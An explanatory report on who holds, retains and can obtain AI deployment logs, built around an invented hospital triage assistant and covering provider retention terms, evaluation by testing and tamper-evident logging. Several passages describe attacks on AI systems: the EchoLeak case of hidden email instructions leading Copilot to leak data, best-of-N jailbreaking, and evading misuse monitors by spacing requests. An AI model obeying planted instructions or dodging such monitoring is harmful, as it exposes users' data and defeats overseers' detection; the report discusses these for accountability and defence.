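# Access to AI deployment logs: who holds them, who can obtain them, and who can therefore evaluate the system

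## What deployment logs contain and who holds each part

A deployment log is any record that software makes automatically while an AI system is serving real users, such as the time of a request, an error code, or the name of the model that answered. The part that contains what people typed and what the system answered is the interaction log. Investigators use deployment logs to reconstruct failures. Evaluators, who try to establish whether a system works and is safe, use them to study how it performs with the people who depend on it.

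The records rarely sit in one place, because many AI systems run one company's model inside another company's software, on a cloud company's computers, for a customer that built none of it. Each of these organisations keeps some records and never sees others. This division suggests that whoever controls the logs decides who can evaluate the system. How far that holds depends on what the evaluator wants to know, because anyone who can send the system questions can learn a lot from its answers without seeing the logs.

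### A hospital and its suppliers

In an invented example, a European hospital group uses an AI assistant in its emergency departments to help with triage, the decision about how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. The hospital group is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It bought the assistant from a software vendor, the system provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name. The vendor pays to use a model made by another company, the model provider, rather than training its own. The vendor's software sends requests to that model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. The requests go to a cloud host, a company that runs model providers' models on its own infrastructure. The patient has no contract with the vendor, the model provider or the cloud host, and has probably not heard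 of any of them.

Hosting arrangements vary. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT itself, whereas Microsoft hosted a model developed by the French company Mistral. A hospital could run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, and then no outside host would receive anything.

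### One message and the records it creates

A 36-year-old man with asthma arrives at night. The input is the message he types into a tablet at the front desk, reporting that he is wheezing and has used his inhaler four times without relief.

The vendor's software adds a system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions, such as to use the hospital's urgency scale and never send anyone home. Next it looks for relevant documents. The invented assistant draws on both clinical guidelines and real past cases, like the research assistant described in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026). The software also makes a tool call, which is a request to another program, to look up earlier admissions in the hospital's patient records. It then combines all of this into one long request and sends it off.

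Safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) check the request on the servers that run the model, and a routing rule may send it to a different model. The model then generates hidden reasoning, which is text it works through before answering, and outputs a suggestion that the patient can wait an hour. The server returns this answer with a model identifier, and a nurse accepts or overrides the suggestion. Some hours later, the patient has either gone home well or been admitted to intensive care.

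Two of these records need explaining. The first is the hidden reasoning, which the vendor pays for but cannot read. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text. Customers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty field. Both come with an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which Anthropic's servers decrypt when the customer sends it back. A vendor that tells the model to write its reasoning into the answer instead may receive a refusal. OpenAI also keeps reasoning text out of its API responses, but it reports how much the model produced. The vendor can therefore archive the encrypted reasoning behind every triage suggestion and still not know why the model rated an hour's wait as safe.

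That matters for investigations. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposal for reporting security incidents with AI agents,

 includes reasoning text among the records that companies need to save. It also includes any memory the agent can write to, since manipulated material may exist only briefly and be gone once the incident is over. Reasoning text has limits as evidence, though. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer.

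The vendor also receives the results of classifier and routing decisions, but not the rules that produced them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request, the vendor receives a refusal, usually with a category such as "bio" and a short explanation. Harmless life-science work can trigger that category, so a message about a suspected poisoning conceivably could too. If the vendor has switched on automatic fallback, another model answers and the response names it. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model. For about an hour, later messages in the same conversation can also go straight to the substitute model, without the marker that showed the first switch. A vendor that stores only the text of the conversation would have no record of the switch.

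### Who holds what

The table shows who usually holds each part of the triage assistant's logs. "Model operator" means the company that runs the model on its servers, either the model provider or the cloud host.

| Record | Who normally holds it | What the others have |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Vendor; the hospital, if the software gives it a copy | The model operator may keep a copy for a time |
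| System prompt | Vendor | The model operator receives it with each request; the hospital seldom sees it |
| Retrieved documents | Vendor; the hospital, for its own guidelines and cases | The model operator receives the passages without the library behind them |
| Tool calls | Vendor; the hospital's record system, for its own side | The model operator receives whatever the vendor puts into the request |
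| Hidden reasoning | Model operator, if it keeps it | The vendor has a summary, an encrypted copy or nothing |
| Safety-classifier results | Model operator | The vendor sees a refusal and often its category |
| Routing | Model operator | The vendor sees which model answered |
| Model identifier | Vendor, from each response | The hospital has it only if the vendor passes it on |
| Staff action | Hospital | Nothing, unless the nurse responds inside the vendor's software |
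| Patient outcome | Hospital, in part; the patient and later doctors | Nothing |

Settings and contracts can change which company holds a record. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud business keeps prompts and outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a limited period when customers use the model through Bedrock, its model-hosting service. AWS staff may review these records, but Anthropic does not receive them. AWS does not keep prompts or outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. A vendor that switches between the two models therefore changes who holds its patients' messages, perhaps without meaning to.

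Suppose the man with asthma did need a doctor at once. The vendor's prompt may have set the threshold too high, the assistant may have retrieved an outdated guideline, or the model may have overlooked the four uses of the inhaler. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents in roughly this way, into faults of the system, faults of its context and errors in handling the task, and match each to the records that would reveal it. Here the vendor has the prompt, either the vendor or the hospital may have the guideline, and only the model operator could have the readable reasoning. The hospital may be unable to find out why the patient deteriorated, and the model provider, which could examine the reasoning, does not know that anything went wrong.

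Published cases show the same gaps. Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public advisories they could tell that the filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised them and complied anyway. They wrote that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning to determine this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state auditor complete and timely data, which delayed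 later audits.

Some of the information an evaluator needs is never recorded. Kalkar and colleagues observe that often nobody collects information about what happens when people use a system. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, found that even developers, hosts and application providers have only partial information. If the nurse overrides the assistant by walking over to a doctor, no log will contain the override.

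### Testing a system and studying its use

An evaluator with none of these records can still test the system, because testing requires only the ability to query it. Triage is a good example of how much testing can reveal.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health assistant from outside. They wrote 60 short patient cases, varied each in 16 ways and collected 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when a patient mentioned thoughts of taking pills, but in none when the same message also included normal laboratory results. A reader of logs could easily miss this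 effect because real logs seldom contain the same patient twice with one detail changed, so testing is better for showing that the detail made the difference.

The failure rate is less certain. The test required the assistant to pick one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried other formats on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. In an asthma case that the researchers added, three of five models recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in only 0, 4 and 6 of 25 when they had to choose a letter. The result was reversed in a second experiment on the original four emergency cases, where six models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% in free text. The 50% is debatable, because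 every free-text error was advice to seek care the same day, which the scoring placed one level too low.

So testers can check and correct one another without any logs, and this is the best evidence for the objection. What they cannot establish by querying is which format resembles real use. They also lack the mix of patients. The failure rate in use is a weighted sum:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of patients of kind *k*) × (failure rate for kind *k*)

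Testing estimates how often the assistant fails with the kinds of patient the tester thought of. Records of use show how often each kind of case occurs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no under-triage in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble lay in cases with an "element of time". The same measured rates would imply that the assistant misses about 5% of real emergencies if a tenth are of the difficult kind and the rest are textbook cases, but about 26% if half are difficult.

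Testing can partly show which patients the system fails. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the patient's stated race and sex and found no significant effect, although their data were compatible with anything from 8 points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. A label in a written case also captures little of how people of different ages, languages and degrees of distress describe a symptom. Testing cannot show what happened after the assistant gave its advice. A bad suggestion may harm nobody if nurses always override it, and only the hospital can find out, by linking the interaction log to its staff and patient records. The log alone is not enough because it records the assistant's advice to wait an hour without indicating that the advice was wrong.

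### The best-informed evaluator is usually the operator

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of the ChatGPT Health test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." She may be right, since the format experiments give her claim some support. But checking it would require comparing the test cases with real conversations, which OpenAI holds. The company releases figures from those conversations when it chooses. For example, Digital Health Insights reported OpenAI's statement that roughly 70% of health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. Outsiders could not have produced that figure and cannot verify it.

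*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between access and independence. An evaluation is independent when the company under assessment does not control the questions, the methods or the published findings. The operator usually has the fullest evidence, but it also has a stake in the result. The paper's example is Waymo, the driverless-car company. Public crash databases list incidents but not the miles driven, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. A study with access to Waymo's own mileage data could compare 7.14 million driverless miles with human driving. Lin and colleagues do not dismiss such work, which would often be impossible without the operator. They ask operators to disclose how they collected the data, defined the events and chose the comparison, and they want outsiders to replicate the analysis where feasible.

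They also warn against assuming that access to logs is enough to evaluate a system. Companies collect most operational data for monitoring or compliance, and a count of incidents is of little use for judging safety without the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Their position paper is about driving and reports no experiment, but the point applies easily to other systems. Ten complaints about the triage assistant would be more worrying after a thousand patients than after a million.

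In the hospital's case the tension is worse than with Waymo, because no single operator has the full evidence. An evaluator would need records from the vendor, the model provider and the hospital group, and each has some reason to withhold them. The vendor wants to keep its customer, the model provider wants to protect its model, and the hospital group wants to defend its purchase. Lin and colleagues warn that information nobody collected from the start may be impossible to recover later. If the hospital wants to know in a year how often its nurses overrode the assistant, and what happened to those patients, it has to arrange for those records before the first patient uses the tablet.

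## Reading the provider's terms: retention, access and deletion

In the example, the vendor has a contract with the model provider, but the hospital group does not. When the provider writes that "customers" control their data or will receive a warning, it therefore means the vendor. The hospital group has the same rights only if its contract with the vendor grants them.

The vendor's agreement usually consists of commercial terms, a data processing addendum (the contract that European law requires when one company handles personal data for another), special terms for particular products, and help pages that give the actual retention periods. The special terms deserve the closest reading. Under Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, even if it has promised the customer zero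 retention. A vendor that signed a zero-retention agreement in 2025 and hasn't checked the terms since could easily misinform the hospital about what is retained today.

### What the provider keeps

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of stored data in its API documentation. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs to detect misuse. These logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm. The second kind, application state, is data that a feature has to store to work, such as a conversation that the software will continue.

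How long OpenAI keeps application state depends on the endpoint, the API address to which a program sends a given type of request. OpenAI stores response data from the Responses endpoint for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. It stores conversations from the Conversations endpoint until the customer deletes them. For speech transcription, it keeps neither kind of record. The vendor's programmers may therefore have chosen an endpoint only because it was easier to use, without considering that their choice would determine whether a transcript still existed a year later.

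Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar rule. Anthropic ordinarily deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for features that store data under the customer's control, separate agreements, enforcement of its usage policy and legal duties.

Under the enforcement exception, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs of conversations its classifiers flag as violations for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven. This does little to help the hospital evaluate its triage assistant, because the classifiers look for people misusing the model. If the assistant wrongly tells a man describing his asthma to wait an hour, the conversation will look harmless and be deleted on schedule. The conversations the provider still has are mostly suspected misuse, which would be a poor sample for measuring how often the triage advice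 is wrong.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out who may read the data retained from these models. By default, no Anthropic staff can read it. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access.

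### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts or responses after it has answered. OpenAI grants this only to customers it approves. It also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs but does not restrict the storage of application state. A vendor with this option could truthfully tell the hospital that OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs contain no patient messages, even while OpenAI stores whole conversations for the vendor's use.

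Even full zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. Some endpoints, including Conversations, may store application state regardless of the setting. Encrypted data cached from recent prompts can stay on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours, and anything the assistant sends to an outside service falls under that service's rules. OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, with advance written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this arrangement, which it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it.

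To store data in OpenAI's European region, a customer needs approval for zero retention, Modified Abuse Monitoring or one of the newer alternatives, so European customers may end up with one of these options without seeking it. If a vendor promised the hospital to keep its data in Europe, the provider may therefore have no readable copy.

Zero retention applies only to the provider's side. An answer on Microsoft's support forum about Azure OpenAI, the company's hosted version of OpenAI's models, lists what the customer must still handle separately: application logs, tracing, stored files, chat history, and requests and responses saved by the customer's own software. These records make more work for a privacy officer, but they may be the only ones available to an investigator.

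### Getting hold of the provider's copy

None of these retention clauses entitles a customer to a copy of the abuse-monitoring log. AWS warns that turning off storage in the Responses API does not guarantee zero retention, because some models may still keep data for safety review, and that the customer cannot retrieve those data through the API. If the patient's conversation were kept for this reason, the vendor whose software produced it could not retrieve the record that way.

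Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) offers two indirect routes to a transcript. When the contract ends, the customer has 30 days to request a copy of all its data still in Anthropic's possession, but few vendors would cancel a contract to obtain one transcript. More practically, Anthropic must give reasonable and timely help when a customer has to answer a person's request for their own data. The patient could ask the hospital, which could ask the vendor, which could ask Anthropic. But European law normally gives an organisation a month to answer such a request, and by then the 30-day copy may have been deleted.

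Customers who use Anthropic's own applications have better access to logs, because its Compliance API lets an organisation collect transcripts of sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool, and Cowork, an assistant for office work. Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines for six years by default, though the API does not capture those under zero retention.

The addendum also gives customers a right to audit Anthropic's controls and its compliance with the addendum. Anthropic will supply reports from its annual outside audits. A customer that wants its own audit can have one a year, at its own expense, after agreeing the scope and dates with Anthropic. The annual limit doesn't apply if there are signs of non-compliance or a data protection regulator demands an audit. The customer may use the results only to confirm compliance with the addendum or to meet regulatory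 audit requirements. An auditor could check that Anthropic deletes records on time, but could not use this clause to find out whether the model gives safe advice to people with asthma.

A hospital should also check the entry for special categories of personal data in the published addendum. The entry is "None", but European law treats health data as a special category. Before sending any patient's message, the vendor should get the entry changed or have Anthropic explain in writing why no change is needed.

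### Buying the model through a cloud host

A vendor that buys the model through a cloud host has to read both the host's terms and the model provider's, because the host may hold the retained data. Amazon's customers, for example, can get Claude through two easily confused services. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model and the retained data stay with AWS. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data itself, as it does for direct customers. An investigator therefore needs to know which service the vendor uses to know which company to ask for the data.

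The terms also change quickly. In an earlier version, Anthropic stated without qualification that its technology gave it no access to customers' content on the cloud platforms, but the current version makes that statement subject to Section F. In June 2026, AWS required Bedrock customers to let it share Claude Fable 5 prompts and outputs with Anthropic, with retention for up to 30 days. Anthropic now states that the retained data stay in AWS, although Section F still provides for Anthropic to process them on the customer's behalf. Anyone reconstructing an incident from June needs the June terms, so a vendor should save dated copies.

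The table shows the terms as of early December 2026, except for Amazon's retention settings, which date from June. The Google row comes from Anthropic's documentation and covers only Claude. Google's own Gemini models have separate terms.

| Company | Default copy | Who holds it | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; application state varies by endpoint | OpenAI | By approval, with exceptions |
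| Anthropic | Up to 30 days; at least 30 days for Covered Models | Anthropic | By agreement; for Covered Models, eligible customers only |
| AWS (Amazon Bedrock) | Depends on the model; 30 days for Covered Models | AWS | The customer can choose it, but AWS then blocks models that require retention unless it has approved an exception |
| Google Cloud (Claude only) | 30 days for Covered Models | Google Cloud | For Covered Models, eligible customers only |
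| Microsoft Azure | Abuse-monitoring logs for Azure OpenAI; 30 days for Covered Models | Microsoft, for Azure OpenAI | By approval, for a whole Azure OpenAI resource; for Covered Models, eligible customers only |

### The 2026 dispute over retention

The first Covered Models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners and sells Fable to customers generally, with extra safeguards. From 9 June 2026, it required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for both, on every platform. Most customers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their data, but the rule affected organisations with zero retention. Those that bought directly from Anthropic had to switch retention on for each workspace (a separate area of a customer's account) and accept Section F before they could use the models. The change applied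 only to later requests, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described another example, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation might look innocent by itself.

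*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses still declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. A retention rule that preserved evidence about how people used Fable 5 therefore also deprived the public of an independent evaluation of it.

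*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects personal data and allows a supplier to store them under a suitable contract, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates it is too strong. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific objections. Companies would have had to tell all their own customers that another firm was holding their data, and then update their contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

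In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that its own business might suffer, especially if competitors did not adopt the same policy. The next week, OpenAI chose not to adopt it. On 19 August, it previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). With this approach, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. If the systems detect a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose whether to show OpenAI the conversations behind it.

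Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or signs of stolen passwords. They send any flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the safeguards were ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

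Thirty-day retention is still the default for every model listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added on 9 November, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement overstates the change. Anthropic offers zero retention for the Fable models temporarily, may withdraw it, and limits it to eligible customers' own internal business applications. A triage assistant that a vendor sells to hospitals is not an internal application of the vendor. Vendors of certain products built on Claude may offer zero retention to their business customers, but only under terms agreed with Anthropic, so the hospital should ask whether its vendor has such terms. Anthropic is rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases, and submitting its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* application form does not guarantee access.

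OpenAI now lists Private Safety Processing among its API data controls. Customers who provide their own storage keep zero retention. But OpenAI can, with written notice, move particular customers to a version in which it holds their encrypted content and no person reads it unless the law requires that, or to Safety Retention, in which people may read it. The two companies' policies are therefore closer than the August headlines suggested. Anthropic requires retention for certain models from every customer that lacks an exemption, while OpenAI can require it of individual customers.

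### Privacy, detection and control of the evidence

There is a sound case for storing some data because, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system cannot detect behaviour over time without keeping some record of it. The case for keeping it for 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has not argued that detection requires exactly that period, and has not disclosed how long the rolling window will be under the new system. An attacker who spaced requests widely enough might escape detection. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* was written, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to judge an activity unsafe, so outsiders cannot easily tell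 how much extra misuse either system catches.

The privacy gain is real but smaller than "zero retention" implies. Software has to read a conversation to scan it, even if no employee can read it. The Stack reports that under Anthropic's new arrangement, customers must still store data for its systems to monitor. Willing advises buyers to ask separately about prompts, responses, metadata and safety signals, because a provider can discard the first two and keep the rest.

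Private Safety Processing changes who can read a conversation after an alert, which matters for investigations. When Anthropic holds the data, its reviewers can open a flagged conversation and judge it themselves. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI might know that a customer had triggered a severe alert about cyberattacks, but it would depend on that customer to show what happened. A customer whose password was stolen would have good reason to cooperate, but one that was misusing the model would control the evidence against itself and have no reason to share it.

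Gogia says OpenAI's approach leaves the provider with the alert and the customer with the case. He also cautions that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record, and that OpenAI does not present it as one, so someone still has to do the forensic work. Help Net Security tells security managers that with Anthropic's system, too, "the alert queue is now yours to staff." Wells Fargo, which helped Anthropic with the design, has staff for that, but a small software company with one triage product may not.

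Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also are not designed to catch bad medical advice, which is what the hospital is looking for. They may still help the hospital incidentally, by leading the vendor to store conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

### A complaint on day 45

Suppose the nurse accepts the assistant's suggestion, and the man with asthma waits an hour and ends up in intensive care. On day 45, his sister complains to the hospital.

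If the vendor had ordinary 30-day retention, the provider's or cloud host's copy is almost certainly gone, because no classifier had a reason to flag the conversation. The vendor can still investigate from whatever it saved itself. If it built the assistant on OpenAI's Conversations endpoint and has not deleted the conversation, OpenAI still has the text. Otherwise the model provider has no copy. At best, the provider could run the request again, if the vendor saved the request and the same version of the model is still available.

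The vendor could have negotiated a longer retention period earlier, since Anthropic allows separate agreements on retention. Anthropic also keeps data associated with feedback and bug reports for five years, so it would probably still have a record of the answer if the vendor had reported it as a bug in the first month. But the vendor did not know that anything had gone wrong, and the hospital, though it knew a patient had deteriorated, had no reason yet to suspect the assistant.

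With zero retention, the provider never stores a copy, so the delay makes no difference to what it holds. A court order can stop a provider from deleting records, as one did in 2025 for OpenAI's API customers without zero retention, according to VentureBeat, but it cannot recover a conversation the provider never stored. Only the vendor and the hospital can investigate, using their own records. Zero retention at least makes the need for those records obvious from the first day. A vendor with 30-day retention may assume that the provider has a backup, and discover only after a complaint that the vendor could not have retrieved it anyway.

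The vendor is most likely to still have the conversation on day 45 if it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or Private Safety Processing with its own storage. The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers can apply their own retention policies to the data. However, the vendor may have set its storage to delete data after 30 days, since its cloud provider charges for the space. If OpenAI stores the encrypted content instead, and deletes it on the usual schedule for abuse-monitoring logs, that copy will also be gone by day 45.

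Even in the best case, the only surviving copy belongs to the vendor, and neither the hospital nor Anthropic or OpenAI can examine it unless the vendor shares it. The hospital would have to ask the company whose product may have harmed its patient for the evidence, and would have no second copy to check it against. To avoid that, the hospital needs a contract that requires the vendor either to keep every conversation for a stated period and hand it over on request, or to send the hospital a copy of each conversation as it takes place.

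## Keeping a log of your own as a deployer

A deployer that wants a log it controls has to record traffic where it leaves the deployer's own systems, because other companies run everything beyond that point. Software at this API boundary can copy each outgoing request and each incoming answer. A hospital that had built its own triage assistant could do this directly. The hospital group in the example bought its assistant, so the vendor's software calls the model, and the vendor has to do most of the recording.

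The vendor may not already be keeping a deployment log. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on tracing data through AI systems, describes a study of 110 open-source machine-learning applications, which had the most logging statements for model training and the fewest for deployment.

### Where to make the copy

Logging in the application itself gives the most complete record, because only the vendor's software can record which hospital visit a message belongs to, which version of the prompt it used and what the nurse clicked. But programmers have to add logging to every feature, and they may forget one.

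A gateway, a program through which all requests to the model pass, avoids that problem, but its settings need checking. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* describes one on Azure. Once an administrator turns on logging, the gateway records the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but it records the text only if the administrator turns on a separate option. It splits messages larger than 32 kilobytes into numbered pieces and gives each request and its response a shared ID, so that someone can join them later. With Cloudflare's gateway, a single line in a request keeps the metadata and discards the text. If a programmer added that line during testing and forgot to remove it, the hospital's log would show when conversations took place but not what was said.

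Cloud hosts also offer logging. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains how Bedrock customers can save full requests and responses in their own storage. This logging is off by default and covers only calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint. It does not record calls through another endpoint, bedrock-mantle, which Anthropic lists among the platforms for Claude.

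Google Cloud customers must switch logging on too, and can choose to log only a fraction of requests to save money. At a setting of 0.1, there is a one in ten chance of finding any particular patient's conversation. For Claude, logging works only on single-region endpoints, so a vendor that chose the EU-wide endpoint to keep patients' data in Europe would have no log from this source. The simplest check is to send a test message through the live assistant and look for it in the log.

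### What to record for each request

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case much like the triage assistant. A health system uses AI to draft visit notes, and its safety office finds that patients with abnormal test results were followed up late. To investigate, the office needs to know the version, prompt templates and settings in use at each visit, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits. The table adapts the paper's approach to a single triage request.

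| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Time of the request and the answer | Did the advice come before the nurse's decision? |
| Visit code, conversation ID and message number | Which patient's outcome belongs with this advice, and what had the patient already typed? |
| Device or staff code | Where did this happen, and who can describe it? |
| Full text sent, with system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results | Did the model have the right facts and instructions? |
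| Full answer, reason for stopping and text shown on screen | What did the nurse read, and was anything missing? |
| Model requested and model named in the response | Did a different model answer? |
| Software version, prompt version and settings | Had the vendor changed anything? |
| Request ID from the model operator | Can the operator find its own record? |
| Nurse's action and its time | Did the advice affect the patient's care? |
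| Sequence number and hashes | Has anyone altered the record since? |

A model name may not identify the exact version that produced a response. In Google Cloud's logs, for example, the version field for Gemini models often contains only "default".

The visit code matters because requests sent without a user identifier are harder to trace after an incident. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, lists the missing identifier as one such fault. The hospital can use a random code and keep the key that links it to the patient. The vendor and the model provider then cannot identify the patient from the code, although the message itself may still reveal who the patient is.

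If a vendor says it follows an industry standard for logging, the hospital should ask what that includes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives common names to many of the fields above. But it makes recording the input, the output and the system instructions optional, with a warning that the messages are likely to contain personal data, so a vendor could follow the standard without keeping a record of anything a patient typed.

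Each change to the system needs its own log entry. If the vendor rewrites the system prompt, the entry should contain the new text, the time it took effect and the name of the person who approved it. Otherwise an investigator may see that the advice changed but not know who decided to change it.

### What the vendor cannot record

Model providers withhold the raw reasoning, as Anthropic's documentation showed earlier. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, states that a response includes a summary only if the request specifies one. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar option, along with an encrypted version of the reasoning. The vendor has to turn summaries on before an incident, because the setting is part of each request.

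Summaries take little space to store and may suggest where to look, though they are weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. The encrypted copy is also worth saving, although it would help an investigator only if the provider decrypted it. OpenAI customers with zero data retention must request the encrypted copy explicitly. Anthropic sometimes returns part of the reasoning in a separate "redacted" block, and software that looks only for ordinary reasoning blocks will drop it without an error. Encrypted reasoning from Anthropic's newest models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so it may become useless if that account is closed.

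The vendor can log even less about classifier scores, routing rules and changes on the provider's servers. It can record refusals, the name of the model that answered and the number of reasoning tokens. If the number of reasoning tokens suddenly halved for similar cases, something might have changed on the server, but the vendor could not tell what.

The vendor's record of an answer is also only the vendor's own account of what it received. *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers attach a signed statement to each response, linking it to the request and listing any changes intermediaries made. Without such a signature, a model provider could dispute the vendor's copy, and the hospital could not settle the dispute from the log alone.

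### Making later changes visible

The vendor has an interest in what the log shows, so the hospital needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, calculates each record's hash like this:

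hash of record *n* = SHA-256(hash of record *n* − 1, *n*, contents of record *n*)

SHA-256 is a standard hashing method. In practice there are four steps:

1. The software starts the chain with a fixed value, since the first record has no predecessor.
2. For every new record, it calculates the hash from the formula and stores it with the previous record's hash.
3. At set times, it sends the latest hash and the number of records to a third party.
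4. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with what the third party holds.

Suppose the conversation with the asthma patient is record 5,000 of 6,000, and somebody changes "wait an hour" to "see a doctor now". The hash of record 5,000 no longer matches the one stored in record 5,001. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate that hash and the 1,000 after it, which a computer can do almost instantly. The third step is therefore essential, because the person cannot change the copy held elsewhere.

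Auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, as Ojewale and colleagues write, but only if the auditors have a final hash from an independent source. The beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains in describing its own audit log. If the vendor deleted the last 500 records, the remaining 5,500 would still pass the test.

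The hospital could hold the deposited hashes itself, which would protect it against changes by the vendor. An outside timestamping service would be more convincing in a dispute between the two. The service receives only the hash and the count, not patient data. The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), which adds trusted timestamps to records of AI agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping. Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website security certificates, uses a related structure.

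A matching hash proves that the records existed in their present form when the vendor deposited the hash. It does not prove that they were accurate, and it does not protect them before the deposit. If the vendor deposited a hash once a day at midnight, somebody who learned at three in the morning that the patient was in intensive care would have 21 hours to rewrite the record before the next deposit. Hourly deposits would reduce that to an hour at most.

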